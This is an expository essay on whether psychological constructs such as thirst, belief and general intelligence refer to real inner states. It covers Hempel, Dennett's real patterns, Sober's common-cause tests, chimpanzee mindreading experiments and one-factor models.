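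Hempel held that to say a theory's entities exist is to say that the theory is true, or strictly, that its Ramsey sentence is true. He applied this to particles, to drives and habit strengths, and even to terms with explicit definitions. He therefore denied that theoretical terms could be divided into those that refer to something real and those that don't. MacCorquodale and Meehl could accept most of this, since they had already granted that an intervening variable exists in a trivial sense when its laws hold. They could still distinguish intervening variables from hypothetical constructs by how much has to be true besides those laws.

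### What surplus meaning adds

Hempel escaped the dilemma by rejecting the assumption in step 2 that a theory's only purpose is to support deductions from one observation to another. Scientists also make inductive inferences, in which the evidence makes the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

Hempel's example was a toy theory of white phosphorus. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. Hempel counted "white phosphorus" and "ignition temperature" as the theoretical terms. The theory does not imply that everything with the five features is white phosphorus, so nobody can deduce from those features that something will burst into flame. Craig's method therefore yields only logical truths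 from this theory. The Ramsey sentence is just as empty, because properties that nothing has would satisfy it.

Yet the theory is useful. A chemist who finds a lump with all five features will infer that it is probably white phosphorus and keep it somewhere cool. Each feature occurs without the others in other substances, so finding all five together is strong evidence. Psychologists are usually in the same position. A rat may drink, press a bar or put up with quinine for reasons other than thirst, but a rat that does all three is probably thirsty.

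Someone who wants no surplus meaning could add the purely observational law that lumps with all five features usually catch fire in warm air, which would support the same prediction. But before anyone has warmed such a lump, the reason for believing the law comes from the theory. Hempel's example shows that theoretical terms help people arrive at observational laws, but not that the terms are still needed once the laws are known.

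Realists also claim that surplus meaning leads to predictions about situations the existing laws don't cover. Hempel discusses the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's version of this argument, using temperature as the example. If "temperature" just means the reading on a mercury thermometer, nothing has a temperature in conditions where mercury freezes or boils. If the reading is only one sign of temperature, physicists can add thermometers made of other substances and test their laws over a much wider range. Hempel replied that physicists could equally well redefine temperature each time, without any error of logic. But he granted that people who think of temperature as something with many possible signs are more likely to look for new ones. The same applies to intelligence if the only tests require reading and a psychologist becomes interested in infants or animals.

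The gas in the sealed cylinder gives realists a better example. Suppose again that pressure times volume comes to 12 over the range a chemist has tested. If the gas consists of particles, they take up room. Suppose they fill 0.1 units of the volume, leaving V − 0.1 free, so the law becomes P(V − 0.1) = 12. When V is 6, PV is about 12.2, and a rough gauge might not detect the difference. When V is 0.2, PV is 24. Real gases do depart from the simple law at high pressure, though attraction between the particles also affects the result. The chemist could not predict from the equation PV = 12 alone that it would fail, or in which direction.

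Once someone has measured the departure, an instrumentalist can adopt the corrected equation and drop the particles again. So this argument is also about finding laws. Finding laws is still a good reason for psychologists to posit inner states, since psychology is far from having all its laws.

A claim's surplus meaning, the part that goes beyond the behavioural laws, is worth having only if it connects to something that could turn out otherwise. Hempel described a mock theory of learning that fails this test. Its postulates are the axioms of a non-Euclidean geometry, written in meaningless terms, plus the statement that if the axioms hold, so do the known laws of learning. The laws follow from this theory, but the geometry doesn't predict anything new about learning.

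### Abstracta and illata

Reichenbach, from whom MacCorquodale and Meehl took the phrase "surplus meaning", also distinguished two kinds of unobserved things, abstracta and illata, which correspond closely to intervening variables and hypothetical constructs respectively. Abstracta are constructed from things we already accept, as a centre of gravity is constructed from masses and their positions. If a light rod four metres long has one kilogram at one end and three at the other, its centre of gravity is three metres from the lighter end. A hoop's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in its middle, but that is not evidence that the hoop lacks one. Illata are things inferred from their effects, such as atoms, and a claim about an illatum goes beyond the evidence for it.

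The philosopher Daniel Dennett used these terms to divide psychology in two. He took beliefs and desires to be abstracta, which belong to a theory that treats a person as a black box and predicts what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The other part, "sub-personal cognitive psychology", describes the machinery inside, and its entities are illata. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, Dennett hoped to link everyday talk of belief to physiology in two stages, first reducing it to the black-box theory and then connecting that theory to the machinery.

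Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that claims about centres of gravity are useful but strictly false, while Fred Dretske objected that centres of gravity are perfectly real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answered that a good definition does little to settle whether something is real. He defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but it is of no use to science. He thought we call centres of gravity real because they help to represent real forces, and he needed a similar standard for beliefs.

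### Real patterns

Dennett's standard was compression. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a record of every data point, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. To illustrate this, he printed pictures of 900 dots that showed five black squares on a white ground, with some of the dots changed at random. Giving the colour of each dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, it is shorter to send the rule for the squares and a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so the list takes 90 bits, and the rule doesn't add many more.

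The saving shrinks quickly as the noise grows. With a quarter of the dots wrong, a plain list of exceptions would take 2,250 bits, and even the best code would need about 730. With half of them wrong there is no saving, so by this standard there is no pattern, even though the same program produced the picture.

Dennett used John Conway's Game of Life to get from dots to beliefs. The game runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. With exactly two it stays as it is, with exactly three it is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off. Some arrangements of cells travel across the grid, and a large enough arrangement, of perhaps ten trillion cells, could compute chess moves. An observer could predict what this arrangement will do by applying the rule to every cell, but it would be far quicker, though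 less certain, to work out which move is best for White. This quicker prediction works because the cells form a pattern that can be described in the vocabulary of chess. It doesn't depend on detecting anything hidden, since every cell is in plain view.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. On his view, a clean process produces the pattern and noise then blurs it, which is how Dennett had made his pictures. Dennett also made similar pictures without starting from sharp-edged squares. He scattered black dots thickly around five positions and thinly between them, then sharpened the result by repeatedly picking a small patch and turning it all the colour of its majority. A close look can distinguish the two sets, because the edges in the sharpened pictures are more often out of place,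 but for many purposes "five black squares" describes both equally well. A person's behaviour may likewise follow a neat pattern of belief and desire even if the brain has no neat structure for each belief.

Dennett still thought that beliefs have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing its typeface. Someone who varies the meaning is manipulating a cause, and can predict the effect from what passers-by will come to believe.

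Suppose that Brown and Jones each describe Ella's beliefs, and that both predict her behaviour well over the years but disagree about particular cases, even about whether she will take her own life. Each treats his failures as noise. Dennett accepted that, on his view, both could be describing equally real patterns in her behaviour, and no deeper fact need settle which beliefs are Ella's. He granted that a close look at her in the last moments would favour one prediction, but such a look replaces talk of belief with talk of mechanism. A realist will answer that evidence about the mechanism should decide between Brown and Jones. Whether Dennett or the realist is right depends on whether "belief" is meant to refer to anything in the mechanism, and people who use the word have rarely had to decide that.

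Dennett called his position mild realism and left others to say whether it was really instrumentalism. He had earlier called it instrumentalism himself but came to regard that as a tactical error, according to Stich's *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism is left in the position and proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If a short program can do the interpreting, the system realises the pattern well. This test would rule out patterns that come mainly from the interpreter's ingenuity, which are also a worry when philosophers extend Dennett's view to language models.

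### Whether research methods presuppose realism

Psychologists who design questionnaires have to choose between two kinds of statistical model, and philosophers disagree about what that choice commits the psychologists to. Both kinds include a latent variable, which researchers infer from several measured variables. In a formative model, the measured variables make up the latent one, as education and income make up socio-economic status. In a reflective model, the latent variable explains the measured ones. For example, a researcher might suppose that people agree with "I feel like I can be myself at my job" because their work satisfies their need for autonomy.

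Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, describes a dispute over whether choosing a reflective model commits a researcher to the existence of the attribute. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that it does, partly because an estimate can be mistaken only if there is something to be mistaken about. Brian Hood replied in 2013 that people can test a hypothesis without believing it. He still thought the choice presupposes a weaker kind of realism, the view that evidence could in principle justify a hypothesis about something unobserved. Because formative models can fit the same data, he saw no rational ground for preferring a reflective one unless the researcher hopes to learn about causes. He said much the same about the decision to follow individuals over time. But he agreed with Borsboom that estimating a person's ability requires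 believing that the ability exists.

Peterson answers that researchers need only believe that evidence can show a model to be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits the observations. His main argument uses answers from 1,200 people to twelve statements about autonomy, competence and relatedness at work. One rule of thumb for discarding ambiguous statements leaves a model with all twelve, and another leaves a model with only six. Both models have three latent variables and pass the usual tests of fit. They score 0.946 and 0.998 on one common index, where anything above 0.9 is acceptable. Peterson regards the two models as incompatible. He argues that if good fit justified believing a model to be true, researchers would be justified in believing the twelve-statement model both true and false. They can believe that both models fit without contradicting themselves.

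The argument requires rival models, but the two in the example could both be true of the same people. If three needs explain the answers to all twelve statements, they also explain the answers to any six of them. Even if the models were rivals, Hood could say that data which fit both equally well justify belief in neither. He claimed only that some evidence could justify such a belief, and a tie between two models doesn't refute that. Peterson is more convincing in denying that a researcher must hope for truth to act rationally. A researcher may reasonably choose a reflective model because it gives a short questionnaire that predicts well. But that reason alone gives the researcher no grounds for telling an employer that satisfying the need for autonomy will change how people answer.

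### The line between observable and unobservable

All these arguments distinguish what scientists can observe from what they can't, and some critics think the distinction can't be defended. The philosopher Grover Maxwell pointed out in 1962 that there is a gradual series from looking through a window to looking through spectacles, binoculars and microscopes. Anyone who says that observation stops at a certain point in the series has to explain why it doesn't stop one step earlier or later. If nobody can, the critics conclude, a hypothetical construct defined as something unobservable has no clear meaning.

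This is a serious problem for Wilson, who sorted constructs by whether anyone could observe them in principle. It is less serious for MacCorquodale and Meehl, who counted a rat's slight eating movements as a hypothetical construct even though an experimenter might see them. Calling a state unobserved means only that nobody has checked, which requires no general theory of what people can see.

The 1948 test of vocabulary relies on the word "observable", but Hempel's treatment suggests a way to repair it. The basic words need only be ones that scientists already understand and apply with good agreement, and he was willing to include "hungry" and "tired". Craig's theorem applies wherever someone draws the line between basic and theoretical words, provided the line is definite, so moving it doesn't remove the theoretician's dilemma. Hempel later grew dissatisfied with the picture of theories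 behind his paper, and Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes him as saying in 1969 that this picture was "not strictly untenable" but misleading in several respects.

With this repair, the same word can be theoretical in one study and basic in another. A researcher who asks whether thirst exists can't take it for granted, while one who studies how thirst affects maze learning may have to. What counts as surplus meaning therefore depends on what the people in a dispute already accept.

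### What each reading allows

*On behaviorism, theories, and hypothetical constructs* argues that many behavioural theorists fail to distinguish realism, instrumentalism and pragmatism. The three differ in what they allow someone to do with a sentence such as "the rat is thirsty". The table assumes good evidence for each reading. A "working hypothesis" here is a hypothetical construct that a researcher uses without believing it, as Peterson recommends.

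| | Intervening variable | Real pattern | Working hypothesis | Hypothetical construct believed true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting within the tested range | Yes | Yes, allowing for some noise | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting outside it | Only by assuming that the same laws continue to hold | Yes, for as long as the pattern lasts | It suggests predictions to test | It gives a reason to expect them to come true |
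| Explaining | Shows that the behaviour follows from a law | Shows that the behaviour fits a wider pattern | Answers a "why" question in a way that fits the data | Identifies a cause of the behaviour |
| Intervening | On the outside conditions named in the laws | On whatever changes the pattern, such as the wording of a sign | It suggests inner changes to try | It gives a reason to expect that changing the state will change the behaviour |
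| Asserting existence | Only in the trivial sense that the laws hold | Of the pattern, but not of a separate inner thing for each belief | No | Yes |

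## Testing whether one inner variable links several behaviours

If a single state, thirst, makes a rat drink, press a bar and put up with quinine, then anything that changes that state should change all three behaviours. Neal Miller, who measured thirst in these ways, built an argument on this idea in his 1959 chapter *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts* ("S-R" stands for stimulus and response). An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. A theory that links each treatment directly to each behaviour needs nine links, while one that connects them through thirst needs six, one from each treatment to thirst and one from thirst to each behaviour.

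### What the saving rules out

Connecting m treatments to n behaviours takes m × n direct links, or m + n links through one variable. With one treatment and one behaviour, the variable only adds a link, which was Skinner's complaint. With two of each, both methods take four links, and with ten of each, the variable reduces the number from 100 to 20.

The theory with fewer links also rules out results that the other allows. Suppose that twelve hours without water and an injection of a certain dose of salt both lead rats to drink 8 grams, and that a thirstier rat always drinks more. Under that theory, the two treatments must produce the same amount of thirst. If the deprived rats press the bar 20 times a minute, the injected rats must do so too, and the same concentration of quinine must stop both groups from drinking. Under the theory with nine separate links, the injected rats might press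 5 times a minute or 50.

Ties are hard to interpret because real measures level off. A rat can hold only so much water, so two rats may drink the same amount even though one is thirstier and presses more. A reversal is much stronger evidence against a single variable. If salt makes rats drink more than deprivation does but press less, by more than chance could explain, no single variable that increases both behaviours can explain the results. Group averages are enough to reveal a reversal, so it is easier to check for than the perfect correlation across animals that MacCorquodale and Meehl derived from Hull's theory.

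### Measures that disagree

Miller had already seen a reversal with hunger. Damage to part of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes rats grow fat. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series of commentaries on research into eating and drinking, describes an experiment in which the rats began to overeat within minutes of the anaesthetic wearing off, so being fat does not cause their overeating. Judged by how much they eat, these rats are very hungry.

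*Decreased "Hunger" but Increased Food Intake Resulting from Hypothalamic Lesions* (Miller, Bailey and Stevenson, 1950) reports other tests of such rats. The rats with lesions ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but they worked less hard for it, and quinine in the food put them off more easily. Verplanck and Hayes cite this as a "considerable dissociation" between how much an animal eats and how strongly it performs habits it learned to get food.

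If hunger increases both eating and working for food, the lesion cannot simply have raised or lowered hunger. It may have damaged whatever normally ends a meal, so the rats kept eating. Or it may have made them sluggish, which would reduce bar pressing without reducing hunger, but wouldn't explain why they rejected bitter food, since refusing food takes no effort. Miller and his colleagues evidently trusted the other tests more than the amount eaten. Whichever explanation is right, the theory needs at least one more variable. One variable may still connect ordinary food deprivation to all the measures, because the original theory did not cover lesions.

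Verplanck and Hayes produced a reversal without surgery. Besides measuring how much their rats drank, they weighed the food that each rat ate in the test hour:

| What the rats had for the 21 hours | Food eaten when offered food only | Food eaten when offered food and water |
|---|---|---|
| Food, no water | 1.1 g | 5.6 g |
| Food and water | 2.5 g | 3.6 g |

The rats that had gone without water ate less than the others when offered only food, but more when offered both food and water. Both differences are statistically significant. If both amounts were measures of hunger, the water-deprived rats would have to be both less hungry and hungrier than the others.

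A second variable, thirst, removes the contradiction. Over the 21 hours, the rats without water ate about 11 grams of chow, while those with water ate nearly 20. The rats without water were therefore also short of food when the test began, but they would not eat much dry chow until they had something to drink. The result of the test with food alone therefore depends on thirst as well as hunger. This explanation is reasonable, and the figures for drinking support it. But if a theorist adds a variable every time two measures disagree, the theory soon has as many links as one with no inner variables, and it was having fewer links that made the original theory testable.

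### One response and two

Miller's argument relies on comparing the effects of different treatments. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, proposed a test that can work with one treatment, by checking whether two responses tend to occur on the same occasions. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) compares five causal models. Two of the models' inner variables come from a dispute about chimpanzees. A "behaviour-reading" state concerns what another animal does, and a "mindreading" state concerns what that animal sees or knows.

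| Model | What causes what |
|---|---|
| Long chain | Stimulus → behaviour-reading state → mindreading state → response |
| Short chain | Stimulus → behaviour-reading state → response |
| Direct link | Stimulus → response |
| Fork with an inner state | Stimulus → inner state → both responses |
| Fork without an inner state | Stimulus → each response separately |

Sober and most people in the chimpanzee dispute call all the inner states in these models "intervening variables". But these states are hypothetical constructs by the 1948 definitions, because in each model something occurs inside the animal between the stimulus and the response.

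Data on one stimulus and one response cannot distinguish the chains from the direct link. Suppose that a stimulus produces an inner state half the time, and that an animal responds with probability 0.9 when it is in the state and 0.2 when it isn't. The probability of a response is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55. A direct link that produces a response with probability 0.55 fits the data equally well. Testing animals without the stimulus does not help. If a tenth of them are in the state anyway, they respond with probability 0.27, and a direct link could also produce a response with that probability. Any number of states could be added to the chain without changing these two figures.

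Sober recommends a "razor of silence" in such cases, by which a scientist stays agnostic about a state for which there is no evidence. He rejects a "razor of denial", by which the scientist would conclude that the state does not exist. Skinner's argument for skipping the inner link supports only the razor of silence.

Now suppose that the experimenter records two responses, each with the same probabilities as before, and that the state is the only thing connecting them. When the animal is in the state, it makes both responses with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. When it isn't, it makes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Since each case occurs half the time, the overall probability of both is 0.425. If the responses were independent, it would be 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.3025. Over 1,000 presentations of the same stimulus, the expected results are:

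| Outcome | Fork with an inner state | Fork without an inner state |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses | 425 | 302.5 |
| Only the first response | 125 | 247.5 |
| Only the second response | 125 | 247.5 |
| Neither response | 325 | 202.5 |

Each response occurs 550 times under both models, so counting one response at a time can't distinguish them. But under the model with an inner state, an animal that makes one response also makes the other 77% of the time (425 of 550). Under the model without an inner state, the figure stays at 55%.

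Sober states the difference in terms of screening off. A variable A screens off B from C when someone who knows A learns nothing more about C from B. The stimulus screens off the responses from each other in the fork without an inner state, but not in the fork with one, because there the first response still gives some information about whether the animal is in the state. The inner state would screen them off if anyone could observe it. It is a common cause, meaning that it influences both responses and so makes them vary together.

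A much smaller experiment could already favour one model strongly. Sober uses the law of likelihood, according to which evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable. Suppose that 40 trials produce both responses 17 times, only one response 10 times and neither 13 times, the same proportions as in the middle column. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for this result is

(0.425/0.3025)^17 × (0.125/0.2475)^10 × (0.325/0.2025)^13 ≈ 160

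so the result is about 160 times as probable if there is a common inner state with these probabilities. Sober stresses that a common cause does not always have the higher likelihood. That depends on empirical assumptions, and some assumptions favour separate causes.

### When the correlation misleads

The extra joint responses appear only if the state varies while the stimulus stays the same. Let q be the probability that the stimulus produces the state. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of both responses exceeds the independent value by

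q × (1 − q) × (0.9 − 0.2)²

At q = 0.5, this excess is 0.25 × 0.49, or 0.1225, the difference between 0.425 and 0.3025. At q = 0.95, it is only about 0.023. If the stimulus always produces the state, q is 1 and the excess is zero. Each response then has probability 0.9, and both occur with probability 0.81, as they would if they were independent. The inner state still causes both, but this test cannot reveal it. Failing to find a correlation is therefore poor evidence against a common state unless there is reason to think the state varies. Miller's comparison of treatments can still work, because it does not need leftover variation in the state.

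A correlation can also appear without an inner state. If an experimenter mixes trials with and without the stimulus in equal numbers, and each response has probability 0.9 with the stimulus and 0.2 without it, the two responses occur together with probability 0.425. The arithmetic is the same as before, but now the stimulus is the common cause. The experimenter must therefore hold the stimulus fixed, which is difficult to do exactly, since a noise in the corridor or a change in temperature might affect both responses.

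Even with the stimulus fixed, the shared variable may not be the one the experimenter has in mind. Some rats are more vigorous than others, so a rat that runs fast may also press often, whatever its thirst. Testing one rat repeatedly removes differences between rats, but the same rat may be more alert in the morning. To support thirst in particular, the experimenter would want to show that the correlation holds among behaviours directed at water but does not extend to, say, exploring an empty box.

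Two responses are also not enough to determine how often the state occurs or how strongly it affects them. The table above would be the same if the state occurred 64% of the time and each response had a probability of about 0.81 with it and 0.08 without it. More responses can narrow the possibilities. Psychologists who explain many test scores by one factor rely on having more than two, as do researchers who look for a belief behind several of a language model's answers.

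Sober's earlier paper *Black box inference* (1998) applied the approach to a conditioning experiment and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. The chimpanzee case is more complicated than thirst because it involves the inner states of two animals. The psychologist wants to know whether one chimpanzee is keeping track of what is going on inside another.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

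Adult humans predict what other people will do partly from what those people see, know or want. Psychologists call this mindreading, and have argued about whether chimpanzees do it ever since Premack and Woodruff raised the question in 1978. In the 1990s, most thought chimpanzees did not. Povinelli and Eddy found that chimpanzees begged from a person who faced them rather than one whose back was turned, but begged as readily from someone with a bucket over their head as from someone who could see.

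In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) suspected that the begging tests were unnatural, since chimpanzees usually compete for food rather than ask helpful strangers for it. In an earlier study with the same method, Hare and other colleagues had put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee in cages on either side of a middle cage. Dominants take all the food they can see. The subordinates went much more often for food that a barrier hid from the dominant than for food both could see.

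In the 2001 study, two experimenters placed a piece of fruit behind one of two cloth barriers, always on the subordinate's side. The subordinate watched and could see whether the dominant was watching. In one condition, the dominant's door stayed shut, so it did not see the fruit. In another, the dominant saw the fruit placed behind one barrier, but its door was shut when the experimenters moved the fruit to the other. In the control conditions, the dominant saw everything. The dominant's door then stayed closed until the subordinate had entered the middle cage, so the subordinate had to choose without seeing where the dominant would go. Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairings, with 16 main trials for each pair.

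The subordinates obtained more of the fruit when the dominant had not seen where it was. In each comparison, eight of the nine animals showed a difference, all in the predicted direction. The animals did not improve significantly over the sessions, which suggests that they did not learn the behaviour during the experiment.

The amount of fruit obtained is an imperfect measure, however, because a dominant that does not know where the fruit is will compete less well whatever the subordinate thinks. How often the subordinate stayed away from the barriers is better evidence about the subordinate. It stayed away more often when the dominant had seen the fruit than when the dominant had seen nothing. In the comparison where the experimenters had moved the fruit, six of seven animals showed the same tendency, but the difference was not statistically significant.

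Hare and colleagues also replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not, and the subordinates adjusted their behaviour. But when the subordinates had to choose between two hidden pieces, only one of which the dominant had seen, they did not choose consistently. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition. They may be right, but a sceptic can reasonably ask for a separate test.

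### When sorting cues becomes mindreading

A chimpanzee can't observe another's mind, so even a mindreader has to start from posture, barriers and gaze direction. As Whiten (1996) writes in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, "Mind-reading is not telepathy". He therefore treats mindreading as a special kind of behaviour-reading and asks when behaviour-reading becomes mindreading.

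Whiten's answer resembles Miller's diagram of thirst. Suppose a chimpanzee responds to four signs that a rival can see some food: the rival's eyes point at it, nothing is in the way, the barrier is transparent, or the rival was there when the food was hidden. Each sign affects three responses, such as taking the food, waiting and hiding. Connecting every sign directly to every response would require twelve links. If the chimpanzee sorts all four situations into one class and responds to the class, it needs seven. On Whiten's view, a chimpanzee reads minds when it groups outwardly different situations by the mental state they have in common.

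Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, explains how experimenters test for such a grouping with two of John Stuart Mill's methods. In the method of difference, they change whether the rival can see the food and keep as much else as possible the same. But they cannot change what the rival sees without also changing something observable, perhaps the angle of its head. So they also use the method of agreement, in which they keep what the rival can see the same but vary how they bring it about. If chimpanzees respond alike to a turned back, closed eyes and an opaque barrier, no single one of those cues explains the behaviour.

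Penn and Povinelli doubt that chimpanzees read minds, but they accept a similar definition of mindreading. According to Halina, they define it as producing and using a variable that carries information about another's cognitive state. They accept that grouping different behaviours by the state behind them would count as mindreading. The dispute is over whether any of the experiments shows that chimpanzees do this.

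### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that supposing chimpanzees think about mental states adds no explanatory power. To infer that a rival sees the food, a chimpanzee must first notice some observable sign and know what animals tend to do after such a sign. With that knowledge, it can predict the rival's behaviour without also thinking that the rival sees anything. Their *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* (2004) concludes that a mindreading system is much harder to establish than people had assumed, because it depends on a behaviour-reading one. Philosophers call this difficulty the logical problem.

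Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* describes how the philosopher Robert Lurz turned the objection into a procedure. It takes any explanation in which one chimpanzee attributes a mental state to another, and replaces the mental state with the observable facts on which the chimpanzee must base the attribution. For example, "he will take the banana because he sees it" becomes "he will take the banana because there is a clear line from his eyes to it". The new explanation predicts the same behaviour.

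Halina argues that this is Hempel's theoretician's dilemma applied to chimpanzees. The same reasoning would remove electrons from physics. Halina concludes that psychologists do not need to solve the logical problem before claiming evidence for mindreading. In another paper, *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), Halina goes further and argues that the experiments support mindreading and that the rival hypotheses lack such support.

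Her comparison works against a sceptic who objects to every unobserved state. But behaviour-reading is also a claim about what goes on inside a chimpanzee, and one version of it could be true while mindreading is false. A chimpanzee with a separate rule for every cue will not know what to do when a familiar mental state comes with an unfamiliar cue, but one that groups the cues into a single class may. The harder problem is that the sceptic can allow behaviour-readers to have broad classes too.

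### Tunnels and trapdoors

Tomasello and Call argued that mindreading is the simpler view because it unifies many observations, while Povinelli and Vonk argued that behaviour-reading is simpler because it explains them without extra beliefs about minds. Sober's forks offer a way to test whether mindreading unifies the observations. He combined two experiments by Melis, Call and Tomasello in which chimpanzees tried to steal food from a human competitor. The chimpanzees overwhelmingly reached through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one in the first experiment, and opened a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one in the second.

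*Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews 2016) describes how the combined test would work. A chimpanzee faces both tasks close together in time. If it is a mindreader, a belief about what the competitor can see in one task should make it more likely to form a belief about what the competitor can hear in the other. Choosing the opaque tunnel should then predict choosing the quiet trapdoor, even with the set-up held fixed. If the chimpanzee has instead learned one rule about tunnels and an unrelated rule about noise, neither choice should help predict the other once the set-up is held fixed.

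Chimpanzees may be too good at the tasks for the test to be sensitive. Suppose they choose correctly 95% of the time in each task. Both choices would then be right on about 90 trials in 100 if they were independent, and on 95 if they were connected as strongly as possible. Experimenters would need many trials, or harder tasks on which the animals fail more often. The experimenters would also have to show that the failures do not come from drowsiness or lack of interest, which could cause errors in both choices in a chimpanzee of either kind.

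Kristin Andrews questions a more basic assumption. She doubts that a behaviour-reader would have two unrelated rules, because Povinelli and Vonk credit it with extensive knowledge about behaviour and the ability to form abstract categories. Such an animal could learn that it gets food when the competitor does not detect it, and that an opaque tunnel and a quiet door both prevent detection. Detection need not be mental, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee with this category would link the two tasks as firmly as one that thinks about what the competitor notices.

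Andrews argues that counting adjustable parameters favours neither side. Sober had argued that simplicity can matter because a model with more parameters tends to fit accidents in old data and so predict new data less well. The Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical rule, penalises each extra parameter for this reason, which would put a behaviour-reader with many separate rules at a disadvantage. But in Andrews's view, if chimpanzees of both kinds have lived through the same events and sort them into the same number of categories, their models need the same number of parameters.

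Sober recognised that if the two behaviour-reading rules were linked, no observation could distinguish the hypotheses. His test can still rule out the possibility that a chimpanzee uses two unrelated rules, which some sceptics may have had in mind. It can't show whether the variable that connects the choices should be called "noticed" or "detected".

### Goggles and fake bananas

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that seemed to avoid the problem by giving chimpanzees no chance to learn from anyone else's behaviour. A chimpanzee tries on red goggles, which it can see through, and blue goggles, which it can't. Later it meets one competitor wearing red goggles and another wearing blue. If it steals from the one in blue, it has apparently used its own experience of the goggles to work out that the competitor can't see. Andrews reported in 2016 that chimpanzees and ravens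 had passed versions of this test.

Andrews nevertheless thinks that a behaviour-reader could pass the test. A chimpanzee wearing the blue goggles may learn that it can't do things, without thinking about sight, and then expect others wearing them to be equally helpless. Penn and Povinelli reply that the chimpanzee would have to recognise a general inability to see what is going on, which applies to behaviour it has not yet observed. Andrews answers that "informational condition" would describe this inability just as well as their term "epistemic condition".

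Lurz proposed another design, in which a subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant one takes yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. The subordinate then learns by itself that a red transparent screen makes yellow objects look orange. If the subordinate now takes a yellow banana from behind the red screen, Lurz would conclude that it knows how the banana looks to the dominant. A chimpanzee that tracked only the dominant's line of gaze would leave the banana alone, because the dominant has a clear line to it.

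Buckner replies by applying Lurz's own recipe. The observable basis for judging how the banana looks includes the screen's colour as well as the line of gaze. A behaviour-reader might have learned to treat a yellow object behind a red screen as equivalent to an orange object in the open. It would then expect the dominant to ignore the banana and, like the mindreader, would take it.

Buckner thinks the problem is deciding what any inner state represents. People recognise cows by their looks, their moos and the smell of manure, so a suitably shaped horse in a cow costume, with recorded moos and some manure, could fool us. Few would conclude that we have no concept of a cow, only one of a cow's looks, sounds and smells. Someone who doubts that chimpanzees can represent seeing needs to explain why people can represent cows through such signs when chimpanzees can't represent seeing through line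 of gaze.

Andrews suggests that, on a weaker reading of the logical problem, evidence for any variable that organises the cues in the right way would be enough. Andrews (2005) had already noted that the psychologist Josep Call distinguished approaches to animal prediction by whether the animal uses such organising concepts. If a chimpanzee tracks the connections between seeing and acting, someone who defines mental states by what they do may accept that it is thinking about seeing, but someone who requires it to think of seeing as mental will not. These two people can agree about every correlation in Sober's test and still disagree about whether the chimpanzee is mindreading.

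The correlations can at least narrow down what the shared variable is. If a chimpanzee's choice of tunnel predicts its choice of trapdoor, and factors such as drowsiness do not explain this, the variable cannot be line of gaze alone, since a noisy door does not change where anyone is looking. "Noticing" and "detecting" both remain possible because they group the two tasks in the same way. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a situation in which a competitor detects something without noticing it, and a reason to expect a chimpanzee with the concept of noticing to behave differently there from one with the concept of detecting.

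## Judging whether a statistical factor is a real property

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by proposing that one unmeasured variable, general intelligence or g, influences all the scores. This is Sober's fork with many responses instead of two. Psychologists call such a variable a factor when they infer it by factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work.

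### The one-factor model

Suppose that many people take four tests, and a psychologist rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The one-factor model treats each score as a multiple of g plus an error:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

The multiplier λᵢ is the test's loading, the amount by which the expected score rises when g rises by one unit. The error eᵢ covers everything else that affects the score. The model assumes that the errors are unrelated to g and to one another. The factor g has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

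Let the loadings be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between two rescaled scores is the average of their product, which for tests 1 and 2 is the average of

(0.9g + e₁)(0.8g + e₂) = 0.72g² + 0.9g·e₂ + 0.8g·e₁ + e₁·e₂

The average of g² is 1 and the other terms average 0, so the correlation is 0.72. Every correlation is the product of two loadings:

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
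| Test 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.42 |

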